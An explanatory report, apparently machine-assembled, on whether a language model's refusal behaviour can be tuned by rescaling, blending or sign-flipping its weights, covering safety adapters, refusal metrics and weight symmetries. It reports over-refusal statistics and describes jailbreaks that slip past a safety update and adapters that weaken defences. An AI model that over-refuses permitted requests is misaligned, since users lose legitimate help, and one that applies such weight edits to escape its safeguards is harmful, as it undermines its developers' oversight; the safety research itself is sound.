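# Can a language model's safety behaviour be set by rescaling or blending its weights, or does it depend on their signs and structure?

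## Safety behaviour and the weights that produce it

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they largely determine how the model responds to a request. This includes its safety behaviour, which is whether it refuses, answers, or answers only with limits when a request may cause harm. Anyone who has the weights can also change them after training by simple arithmetic. Rescaling multiplies weights, or a change to the weights, by positive numbers. Blending forms a weighted sum of two or more sets of weights. It is much less clear whether these operations can set a model's safety behaviour, or whether that behaviour depends on finer structure, such as the signs of the weights.

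Suppose a company has a model that refuses certain requests about computer security. It wants a stricter version for the general public and a looser one for verified security professionals, without retraining the model for either. Could an engineer raise some number for the public version and lower it for the professional one, or would she have to change something else in the network?

Two companies faced this problem in 2026 and, by their own accounts, solved it in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, for general use, runs behind additional safeguards that block risky exchanges in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, runs behind more permissive ones. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version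 of GPT-5.4 which the company fine-tuned (trained further, for a narrower purpose) to refuse legitimate security work less often.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but each new version requires another round of training. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) calls it highly impractical to retrain and redeploy a whole model each time a new threat appears or a safety norm shifts. OpenAI's example suggests that a large company can afford one extra version for one field, but not necessarily a separate version for each class of customer or each revision of a policy. This has led to interest in a middle course, in which engineers adjust the stored weights, or a small add-on to them, by arithmetic alone.

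### What safety training changes

The model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part has several heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head might link a pronoun to a name, for example. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one grid of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second grid. Both parts add their output to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model refuses when words such as "I can't" get a higher probability than the opening of an answer.

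Each grid is a weight matrix, W. Multiplying by W makes each output number a weighted sum of the input numbers. A positive input raises the output if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Behaviour such as refusing requests for poisons comes from a great many weights acting together, and no single weight contains the rule.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide the making of a model into three stages: pre-training on a large body of text, instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to do what users ask, and safety fine-tuning, which teaches it to decline some of what they ask. In the plainest kind of safety fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, and an algorithm nudges the weights by small amounts until the refusals become more probable. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives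 the update:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

A safety vector is an update to all of a model's weights that makes the model safer.

Jain and colleagues studied what such an update does inside a network by training a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language. Each request paired a task with an object, because two harmless parts can make a dangerous request. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. Safety fine-tuning taught the model to answer unsafe pairs with a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal. The team then examined the weight change ΔW in the MLP blocks of the last two layers. It pushed the output mostly along directions that the original matrix could hardly produce. It also acted strongly on the internal vectors of unsafe requests and had almost no effect on those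 of safe requests. Most of this evidence comes from the artificial language, though several of the findings also held in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, two openly released models. In this setting, at least, safety training adds a small correction that mainly affects unsafe requests.

A full update has as many entries as the model has weights, which makes it awkward to store and swap. An adapter is a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns and A is a short, wide one with r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 4, B and A together have 32,768, or about 0.2 per cent as many. But BA can then change the output along at most four independent directions,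 whatever values training gives B and A.

Four may be enough. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, built a safety adapter from pairs of such rank-4 matrices, with about 426,000 parameters for a model of four billion. Engineers can add an adapter, or any other update, at a strength of their choosing by multiplying it by a coefficient α:

W + αΔW

At α = 0 the model has its original weights, and at α = 1 it has the weights that training produced. A value of 0.5 puts the weights halfway between the two, a value of 2 doubles the change that training made, and a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the company in the example could use a single number to set its two versions, α is the most likely candidate.

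### How to tell whether a model has become safer

Three measures recur in this research. The refusal rate is the share of requests in a given set that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. These two rates need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly, for example by explaining a danger without giving instructions. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

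Two hypothetical models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One, the blanket model, refuses all 200. The other, the selective model, refuses 88 of the harmful requests, answers seven safely and five harmfully, and refuses three of the harmless ones.

| Invented model | Refusal rate, harmful requests | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 100% | 0% | 100% |
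| Selective | 88% | 5% | 3% |

The blanket model, which refuses every request, scores perfectly on refusal rate and attack success rate but is useless. Anyone who claims to have made a model safer by altering its weights should therefore also report the measure in the last column.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it refuse many harmless requests. *TRACE* (2026) presents a training method against attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, and tests it on Llama-3.1-8B. As one training setting rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the average success rate of these attacks fell from 31.32 to 23.63 per cent, but refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful requests, rose from 12.15 to 47.52 per cent. The untreated model refused 5.48 per cent of those prompts.

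Over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests do not have to move together, however. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032), although over-refusal ranged from 0.26 to 40.70 per cent. Some models seldom refuse harmless requests and seldom help with harmful ones. The contrast with *TRACE* matters for any proposed safety dial, because separately trained models can differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas a dial on one model may only make it more likely to refuse all requests. Tests of a dial have to measure over-refusal as well as attack success, since attack success can fall in either case.

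The percentages also depend on how each study scores replies, so differences within one experiment are much more informative than differences between experiments. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each reply with a list of standard refusal phrases and counts any match as a refusal, whatever follows. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts full and partial refusals alike, while Lowet and Kurzeja score a partial refusal as half. A model that partly refuses 20 of 100 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 20 per cent if partial refusals count fully and 10 per cent if they count as half. Anthropic grades harm conservatively, and its failures include replies in which the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail.

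Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, score a model by the probability that it gives an acceptable answer, averaged over requests. In practice they sample answers and have a judge model sort them. The score allows for a model refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next. It also helps explain how rescaling or blending weights could adjust safety behaviour gradually. Although each reply either is a refusal or isn't, the probability of refusing can change in small steps as the weights do.

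The prompt also affects these figures, so a fair test of a change to the weights has to keep it fixed. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and to 99.53 per cent with the near-final prompt for Anthropic's consumer service. Over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34 per cent. The weights were the same throughout. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) report in *The Safety Operator* that removing a one-sentence safety instruction from Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, raised attack success from 13.81 to 26.53 per cent and lowered over-refusal from 19.59 to 11.59 per cent. They treat the influence of such an instruction as a "continuous dial" and show that its effect is mathematically equivalent to an update of an MLP matrix, although that equivalent update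 differs from token to token and the stored weights never change.

### Quantity or structure

One possible answer is that safety training has already found the right change to the weights, and developers only have to decide how much of it to apply. Jain and colleagues tested this by varying α, the multiplier on that change. As α rose from 0 to above 1, the network's internal vectors for safe and unsafe requests moved further apart. In the model trained with plain supervised fine-tuning, the weakest training method, values above 1 increased resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) without reducing performance on safe requests. The result is striking if it holds widely, because the improvement needed no new training.

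*CLEAR* (2026) applies the same idea in a working design. For an input vector h, each adapted part of the network computes Wh + gΔWh, where ΔW is a safety LoRA and g is a number that the system sets for each request, giving the adapter more weight when the estimated risk is higher. Lowet and Kurzeja instead let whoever runs the model choose the strength, α. In their tests on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, raising α smoothly improved defence against jailbreaks but also made the model less willing to answer harmless requests. At α = 1, over-refusal was 10 to 18 percentage points higher than in the unmodified model.

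The other answer is that safety depends on structure, meaning which weights change, in what direction and with what sign. An update's direction is the update divided by its overall size. If the direction is wrong, a larger coefficient only increases the unwanted change. Lowet and Kurzeja in effect tested this. They trained one adapter on synthetic advice and stories that exemplify Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. They trained a second, from the same starting point and by the same procedure, on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. The principles adapter strengthened the model's defences, though its training text contained no jailbreaks. The handbook adapter weakened them and also reduced refusals of harmless requests. Because the two updates were made in the same way and applied at the same strength, strength alone cannot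 explain their opposite effects on safety behaviour. The experiments covered models of up to eight billion parameters, and the effects were smaller and more variable in the other model families than in Qwen.

The results of Jain and colleagues pose another problem for the view that rescaling can set safety behaviour. Successful jailbreaks in their artificial language produced internal vectors much like those of safe requests, and the safety update, ΔW, had little effect on them. One type of attack succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time against a model trained with a stronger method. If ΔW multiplied by an input vector gives zero, then αΔW also gives zero for every α, so scaling cannot make an update act on an input it misses entirely. Values of α above 1 did help against jailbreaks in the same study, so the update presumably had a small effect on many of them rather than none. How far a larger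 α can make up for a poor fit between update and input has to be measured.

The two answers can both be right, because they concern different kinds of change. Once training has produced a weight update with a suitable direction, multiplying that update by a coefficient may adjust safety behaviour over some range. This would not show what happens when we multiply the model's original weights by a constant or reverse the signs of some of them.

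The word "sign" can cause the same confusion, because researchers use it for both weights and updates. Suppose safety training lowers one weight from 0.50 to 0.47. The weight is positive before and after, but its entry in the update is −0.03. Reversing the sign of the update and adding it to the original weight gives 0.53, which is still positive. Reversing the sign of the original weight itself gives −0.50, a change more than thirty times as large as the one from safety training. Rescaling the update reverses the weight's sign only at extreme settings. For example, multiplying the original update by 20 before adding it would change this weight to −0.10.

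## What rescaling, blending and sign flips do to a network

These operations are easier to compare once the sign and the size of each weight stand apart. Any weight matrix W equals a matrix S, whose entries are all +1 or −1, multiplied entry by entry by a matrix M of magnitudes, none of which is negative:

W = S ⊙ M

A weight of −0.3 has −1 in S and 0.3 in M. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) use this split to study how far a model can be compressed. Each sign takes one bit to store, however coarsely the magnitudes are stored. In the trained models they examined, the signs were about as random as coin tosses and so could barely be compressed further. An update ΔW can be split the same way, and a sign-only copy of it keeps its S and makes all its magnitudes equal.

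Rescaling changes M and leaves S alone, while a sign flip changes S. Blending can change both.

### How much rescaling can do

Rescaling can mean anything from multiplying all of a model's weights by a single factor to adjusting billions of weights individually. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with seven 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices.

| Positive multipliers | Free numbers | What they adjust |
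|---|---|---|
| One for the whole model | 1 | The overall size of the weights |
| One per layer | 32 | The size of the weights in each layer |
| One per row (or per column) | 917,504 | The strength of each output (or input) of each matrix |
| One per weight | about 3.76 billion | Every magnitude separately |

None of these can change S. But the last, a separate multiplier for each weight, has as many free numbers as full training and 512 times as many as a rank-4 LoRA on every matrix, although the LoRA, unlike the multipliers, can flip signs. Any round of training that flips no signs is a rescaling of this kind, whatever it taught the model. For instance, the fall from 0.50 to 0.47 in the earlier example is a multiplication by 0.94. These multipliers can also nearly cut a connection by shrinking its weight almost to zero, so they can rewire a network considerably. We therefore learn little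 from a claim to have made a model safe "by changing magnitudes only" unless we also know how many multipliers were used.

Allowing only one multiplier per row is much more restrictive. Each row of W produces one output number, and a positive multiplier makes that number larger or smaller without changing which inputs raise or lower it, or in what proportions. Multipliers for W can therefore strengthen a row's existing response to requests about poisons, but they cannot create that response if no row has it.

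### How blending flips signs

Blending seems gentler than reversing a sign, but it can have the same result. Suppose a weight has the value a in one model and b in another, and an engineer blends them as (1−t)a + tb, with t between 0 and 1. If a and b have the same sign, so does every blend of them. If they have opposite signs, the blend passes through zero where the two contributions cancel, at (1−t)|a| = t|b|, which gives

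t = |a| / (|a| + |b|)

With a = 0.4 and b = −0.1, the blended weight (1 − t)a + tb crosses zero at t = 0.8. It is 0.15 in an equal blend and −0.05 at t = 0.9. When two weights have opposite signs, the blend has the sign of the one with the larger magnitude over more of the range of t, and always does in an equal blend.

Adding an update is also a blend, because W + αΔW equals (1−α)W + α(W + ΔW), a mixture of the weights before and after training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the update a task vector and choose its coefficient α by trying several values on held-out data. If a weight w and its entry d in the update have opposite signs, the weight changes sign once α exceeds |w|/|d|, so weights that are small compared with their updates flip first. The weight of 0.50 with an entry of −0.03 flips when α passes about 16.7, while a weight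 of 0.01 with the same entry flips at one third, well below the ordinary value of 1.

A network barely changes when a small step takes one of its weights across zero, because weights of 0.001 and −0.001 both contribute almost nothing. Sakai and Ichikawa prove that if no single training step changes a weight by more than some amount Δ, the weight can end with the opposite sign only if it came within Δ of zero along the way. Deliberately reversing a weight of 0.4, by contrast, moves it by 0.8 in one step. The number of flipped signs is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has changed, since thousands of flips among tiny weights may matter less than a few among large ones.

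### Large changes with no effect

Some very large changes to the weights have no effect on a model's output. The simplest example involves RMSNorm, a step that controls the size of internal vectors in many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families. The residual stream is the vector that represents a token as it passes through the layers. Before each block uses this vector, RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) points out that multiplying a vector by a constant multiplies its root mean square by the same constant, so the division cancels the constant. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13).

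Now suppose an engineer doubles the embedding, which supplies each token's starting vector, and also doubles every matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) writes a block of this type as x + F(Norm(x)), where F is the attention or MLP computation. After the doubling, the block gives

2x + 2F(Norm(2x)) = 2(x + F(Norm(x)))

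The vector is twice as long after every block, but each later block receives almost the same normalised input as before. A final normalisation removes the doubling before the model computes its probabilities, so they are almost unchanged too. The small differences arise because RMSNorm adds a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, as the formula in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows. Some models also reuse the embedding matrix to compute their final scores, and the engineer would have to keep the matrix unscaled for that step.

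The cancellation works only if everything that writes to the residual stream grows by the same factor. Doubling only the embedding would halve the relative weight of what the first block adds. Multiplying every weight matrix by the same number also changes what the model computes. Each attention head has query and key matrices, which together set how much weight it gives to each earlier token, a value matrix, which extracts information from those tokens, and an output matrix, which writes the result to the stream. If all the weight matrices are multiplied by 1.1, the query-key scores grow by a factor of 1.21, so the head concentrates on fewer tokens. The head's output also grows by a factor of about 1.21, because it passes through both the value and output matrices, while the embedding grows by only 1.1.

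The effect may still be small. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes that multiplying a weight matrix by a positive constant leaves the training loss (the model's average error) unchanged, but calls this a "strong idealisation", which biases and residual connections both break. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) estimated the effect in actual training runs and found that, after the opening phase, the loss was not very sensitive to small changes in a matrix's scale. This is reassuring about average performance but much weaker evidence about refusals, which could change noticeably while the average error on ordinary text hardly changed.

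For LoRA the cancellation is exact, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged, and the model uses only that product. Multiplying both by 10 makes the update 100 times stronger, so a coefficient should be applied to the product or to only one of the factors. LoRA software also tends to include its own multiplier. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, W₀h + (α/r)BAh, where W₀ is the frozen matrix and r is the rank. The α in that formula is a constant the developer picks for the adapter, not the coefficient α used in this report. If that constant is 8 and r is 4, the adapter already acts at twice the strength of BA, and a coefficient of 0.5 would bring it back to BA.

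*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the same trade is available throughout a transformer: between query and key, between value and output, and between two of the matrices in many MLP blocks. It also shows that this can mislead people looking for the important parts of a network. A common method ranks attention heads by their gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error changes as its weights do. If an engineer doubles a head's query matrix and halves its key matrix, the head behaves exactly as before, but the query gradient halves and the key gradient doubles. Kim rescaled a small text classifier this way, then removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from both the original and the rescaled copy. The two had made identical predictions before pruning, but the lists of heads to remove differed in four places, and the pruned models scored 50.92 and 94.84 per cent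 on a two-way classification task. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, so it isn't a typical result, but a search for "safety weights" that relies on raw gradients can run into the same problem.

### Sign flips that cancel

Sign changes can cancel in a similar way. Most recent open models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices rather than the two described earlier. For each hidden unit, a row of the gate matrix and the non-linear function produce one number, a row of the up-projection produces another, and the block multiplies the two. It then multiplies the matching column of the down-projection by this product and adds the result to the residual stream. If the gate gives 0.5, the up-projection gives 2 and the down-projection weight is 3, the unit contributes 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. Negating both the up-projection row and the down-projection column gives 0.5 × (−2) × (−3), which is also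 3. Negating only one of them would give −3, reversing the unit's contribution. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that negating both leaves the output unchanged for every input.

The trick works because the up-projection bypasses the non-linear function. In a plain MLP, the values have to go through that function. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so an input of 2 gives 2 but an input of −2 gives 0, and no later sign change can recover the lost value. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists which symmetries come from which parts of a network. Rescaling is possible with functions like ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Functions like tanh, which is common in older networks, allow sign flips because negating the input negates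 the output.

Sign flips can also cancel out in attention heads and adapters. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that a head's output stays the same under any invertible change to its value matrix, provided the output matrix undoes it. The simplest case is negating both. In many recent models, several heads share one value matrix, so negating it means negating all of their output matrices too. In a LoRA, (−B)(−A) = BA, so two adapters can have opposite signs in every entry and still make the same update.

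Sweeney found a much larger family of such changes in models with RMSNorm. An engineer can flip the sign of any position in the residual stream by reversing the signs of the weights that write to it, then cancel the effect by reversing those of the weights that read from it. The root mean square doesn't change, because squaring removes the sign. A residual stream with 4,096 positions therefore allows 2^4096 combinations of flips, and a typical one reverses about half the signs in every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Sweeney shuffled and flipped positions at random in five RMSNorm models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' scores for possible next tokens moved by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, whose older normalisation first subtracts the vector's average, moved the scores by as much as 105.8.

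The sign of a single weight therefore has no meaning on its own. A positive up-projection weight may strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on the sign of the product of the weights along the whole path, including the down-projection weight that follows it. Internal activity is no more reliable a guide to what a network computes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built small networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly unrelated patterns of similarity between their internal vectors.

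This matters when moving updates between models. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of short texts, with an accuracy of 94.5 per cent, then transferred it to a copy of the model with shuffled positions and flipped signs. When he rearranged the adapter to match both the positions and the signs, accuracy was 94.4 per cent. When he matched only the positions, every magnitude in the adapter was still correct and in the right place, but accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, no better than the model without an adapter.

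Blending has the same weakness. If we negate both the up-projection row and the down-projection column of one hidden unit in a gated MLP, the network still gives the same answers to every request. But if we average the original and altered networks, the row becomes (u − u)/2 = 0, so the unit disappears from the blend. Two models trained separately from scratch may differ in this way in many places. Models fine-tuned from the same base seldom do, because fine-tuning mostly leaves each position in its original role. Sweeney found that 96.2 to 100 per cent of positions kept their match in the families he tested. Blending a model with a safety-trained version of itself is therefore much more likely to work than blending two models trained separately.

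### A simple model of refusal

The symmetries show which changes to the weights have no effect. To see what a coefficient on a safety update might do, it helps to reduce refusal to one number for each request. Let the margin m(x) be the logarithm of the probability of refusing request x divided by the probability of answering it. It is positive when refusal is the likelier outcome. A first-order model, which keeps only effects proportional to the coefficient, gives

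m(x) = m₀(x) + αg(x)

Here m₀(x) is the margin without the update, and g(x) is how much the margin rises per unit of α. The model refuses if m(x) is positive.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this kind of straight line for steering, in which an engineer adds a fixed vector to the network's internal vectors while it runs. With steering, the slope is the same for every input. A weight update can affect requests differently, because it adds αΔWh to an internal vector h, and this addition depends on h. Jain and colleagues' safety update would have a large g for unsafe requests and a small g for safe ones.

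Three invented requests to the security company's model have (m₀, g) values of (−1, 3) for a plainly harmful request, (−2, 2.5) for a borderline one from a security professional, and (−4, 1) for a benign one. Each request's margin reaches zero at α = −m₀/g.

| Request | Threshold α | Margin at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 | At α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1/3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 14 |
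| Professional, borderline | 0.8 | −2 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Benign | 4 | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | 1 |

With no update, the model answers all three requests. When α is 0.5, it refuses only the harmful one, which would suit the version for verified professionals. When α is 1, it also refuses the borderline one, which would suit the public version. When α is 5, it refuses all three. In this example, the company gets both products from one update by using two values of α.

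When the model samples its replies, a margin of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of refusal, so the professional version would still answer the harmful request about 38 per cent of the time and would refuse the borderline one about 32 per cent of the time. Moving to α = 1 raises the chance of refusing the harmful request to 88 per cent, but it also raises the chance of refusing the professional's borderline request to 62 per cent. How well one coefficient can serve two groups of users depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how much requests vary within each group.

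A positive coefficient α determines which classes of request the model refuses, but it cannot change the order in which the model starts refusing them as α increases. Doubling the update doubles every g and halves every threshold, so the order stays the same. Suppose someone disguises the harmful request so well that the update barely affects how the model handles it, and the request's values become (−1, 0.2). Its threshold is now 5, but the model starts refusing the benign request at 4, so no value of α blocks the disguised attack without also blocking the benign request. Making the model refuse the attack first would take an update with different slopes, or a second update with its own coefficient.

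### Where the straight line fails

The first-order model is an approximation for small coefficients, and even a network without any non-linear functions departs from it. If training changes two successive matrices, W₁ and W₂, and an engineer scales both changes by α, the product becomes

(W₂ + αΔW₂)(W₁ + αΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + α(ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁) + α²ΔW₂ΔW₁

The straight line leaves out the last term. That term is multiplied by only 0.01 at α = 0.1, but by 9 at α = 3. A deep network contains many such products, and in many of them more than two changes multiply together.

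Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tested weight updates, LoRAs and steering vectors in two models with seven and nine billion parameters. Each intervention pushed a model towards a trait or topic, such as power-seeking. They varied the coefficient that set its strength and compared the probabilities of matched answers with and without the trait or topic. The log-odds rose in a nearly straight line for small coefficients, then curved and levelled off. The models were best at giving a sensible answer of either sort when the coefficient was near zero, and got worse as it moved in either direction.

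Xu and colleagues explain both results by supposing that a large push carries the internal vectors away from the region where the rest of the network can interpret them reliably. In the notation used here, their formula for positive coefficients is

m(α) = (β + kα)D(α) + b, with D(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)²/L)^(−p)

The constant k measures how well the update lines up with the trait, and D represents how usable the internal vectors still are. While D stays close to 1, the formula is a straight line. For large α, D shrinks roughly as 1/α^(2p), so the margin levels off if p is one half and falls back if p is larger. The formula fitted most of the measured curves with R² above 0.95. But it has six adjustable constants for positive coefficients and three more for negative ones, so a close fit to a smooth curve is only modest evidence for the explanation. The levelling off and the loss of competence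 don't depend on the formula, though Xu and colleagues say they left safety-critical content largely unexplored. If refusals behave similarly, a model at very high α might answer harmful requests with nonsense, and its low attack success rate would make it look safe.

The probability of a particular refusal phrase can also fall while the overall probability of refusal rises. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that, as steering grows stronger, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. They found the same pattern in tests on language models. This happens because tokens compete for probability. For example, suppose a model can open its reply with "I can't", "No" or "Sure", whose scores start at 0, −2 and 1 and rise by 2, 3 and 0 for each unit of steering strength α. The probability of "I can't"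 rises from 26 per cent at α = 0 to 58 per cent at α = 1, then drops to 12 per cent at α = 4 because "No" has overtaken it. The combined probability of the two refusals rises from 29 per cent to nearly 100. A researcher who counted only replies beginning with "I can't" would conclude that the higher setting had weakened the model's safety. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the position of the peak also varies with the context, so the best coefficient for one prompt may not be the best for another.

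The slope can have the wrong sign. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier research in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect. A safety update with the same fault would have a negative g for some requests. For example, if a harmful request has m₀ = 1 and g = −2, the model refuses it at α = 0 but answers it at any α above 0.5. An operator who raised α for extra caution would make the model less safe on that request.

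## Whether the signs of the weights themselves carry behaviour

A network's weights start as small random numbers, about half of them negative. Training adjusts these numbers, but Sakai and Ichikawa found that most of them keep their original signs, an effect they call sign lock-in. If this holds generally, much of what a model learns, perhaps including when to refuse, must come from changes in the weights' magnitudes.

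### Why most weights keep their signs

Sakai and Ichikawa measure the effect with a flip ratio, which compares each weight's sign at training step t with its sign at the start:

flip(t) = (number of weights whose sign has changed) / (number of weights)

If training effectively randomised every sign again, the ratio would be about 0.5. In a 12-layer transformer trained for 5,000 steps to predict artificial token sequences, the ratio rose early but typically stayed well below 0.5.

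Their explanation follows a single weight through training. Call it "near zero" when its magnitude is at most ε, and "clear of zero" when its magnitude is at least some larger number ρ. The argument records the moments at which the weight enters one of these zones, which probability theory calls stopping times because an observer can recognise each one as it happens, without knowing the future. It has four steps:

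1. No single training step moves the weight by more than ε, so, by the result described earlier, it must come near zero to change sign.
2. Let h be the probability that the weight, once clear of zero, comes near zero at any time before training ends.
3. Suppose it then gets clear of zero again, on either side. Let g be an upper limit on the probability that it comes back near zero, whatever its history.
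4. Flipping k times takes at least k visits to the zone near zero, so

P(at least k flips) ≤ h·g^(k−1)

For example, if h = 0.2 and g = 0.1, at most 20 per cent of weights would flip once or more, 2 per cent twice or more and 0.2 per cent three times or more. The full theorem adds a small allowance to these limits for the chance that some step exceeds ε.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because a force that kept pulling weights towards zero would break the limit. Sakai and Ichikawa prove that ordinary gradient training stays within the limit under standard assumptions, and that g shrinks as the step sizes and training noise decrease. But g only restricts repeated flips, and a single flip can change a sign permanently. Whether most weights keep their signs therefore depends on h, which has to be measured.

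They estimated both numbers by training character-level models on Shakespeare. In a small model, the number of flips per weight fell off at roughly the predicted geometric rate at several learning rates. Across 12 models, from about 30 million to 12.9 billion parameters, h fell by nearly a factor of ten as the models grew, and g was close to zero in the largest. These larger runs lasted only 1,000 steps. That was long enough for a weight pushed steadily towards zero to cross it, since the weights started at a typical size of 0.02 and the optimiser could move each by roughly 0.0003 per step. But h can only rise as training continues, and commercial language models train for far longer.

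In a further experiment, Sakai and Ichikawa tested more directly what a network can learn through its magnitudes alone. Before training, they generated a regular sign pattern from two small random matrices, then trained networks that kept it. Only the magnitudes needed storing, since a computer can regenerate the pattern from a random seed. On two character-prediction tasks and one text-classification task, the compressed networks were competitive with other methods that use about as much storage. A network can evidently learn a good deal by adjusting its magnitudes, even when its signs have nothing to do with the task.

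Training seldom changes the signs of weights, and in that sense Sakai and Ichikawa are right that the signs "are not really learned", as they write in a plain-language summary for the ICML conference. But the signs of large weights can still carry information, because training affects which weights become large. Suppose four weights start at 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and training takes them to 0.5, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.6. No sign has changed, but training has enlarged the two weights whose random signs happened to help and nearly removed the other two. Reversing the sign of either large weight would now badly damage the network.

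A low flip ratio can also include sign changes that matter. In a model with eight billion weights, a ratio of 0.05 would mean 400 million changed signs, and some of those weights may have crossed zero early in training and then grown large. Sakai and Ichikawa say they did not analyse the role of signs in what a network represents.

### Keeping the signs and discarding the magnitudes

Researchers who study pruning, the removal of weights from a network, had tried to separate the two contributions several years earlier. They started from a finding by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin called the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. The pruned network learned well. It learned poorly when they gave the remaining weights new random values instead, so something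 about the original values mattered.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which property of a lottery ticket's initial weights helps it train well. They replaced the original values with new random numbers, with the old values shuffled within each layer, or with positive and negative values of one fixed size per layer. None of these trained as well as the original values, but all three did better when each weight kept its original sign. With the signs kept, even the fixed-size values worked consistently well, although they removed all differences in magnitude within a layer. Zhou and colleagues concluded that training succeeds from almost any starting values with the right signs but has difficulty moving weights across zero, a problem similar to the barrier that Sakai and Ichikawa later analysed.

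They also tested networks without training the weights. They kept only the weights that had become large in an earlier training run without changing sign, and set each to a constant with its original random sign. The best of these networks classified 86 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, and 41 per cent of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would get about 10 per cent. Because every sign was random and all surviving weights in a layer had the same size, the network's ability came entirely from which signs had survived, the same selection effect as in the four-weight example. The networks were small, with at most six convolutional layers.

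Later results were mixed. Frankle and others reported in 2020 that transferring only the signs of a pruned network to its original starting values worked worse than transferring signs and magnitudes together, according to *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025). Oh and colleagues attribute this to the scale parameters in the normalisation layers, which start at 1 and almost always stay positive, so nearly all their information is in their magnitudes. When the team kept the trained normalisation parameters and the signs of all the other weights but randomised those weights' magnitudes, further training led back to nearly the same solution. They then changed the original training so that the network also worked with untrained normalisation parameters. After that, the signs and a record of which weights survived pruning were enough to bring a randomly initialised network close to the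 accuracy of the unpruned one.

Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, ran the comparison at a larger scale on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They removed 90 per cent of its weights using each of three pruning methods, AC/DC, RiGL and STR. For each method, they kept the list of surviving weights, reset those weights in different ways, and retrained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

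| Values at the start of retraining | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None reset (original pruned network) | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
| Learned signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
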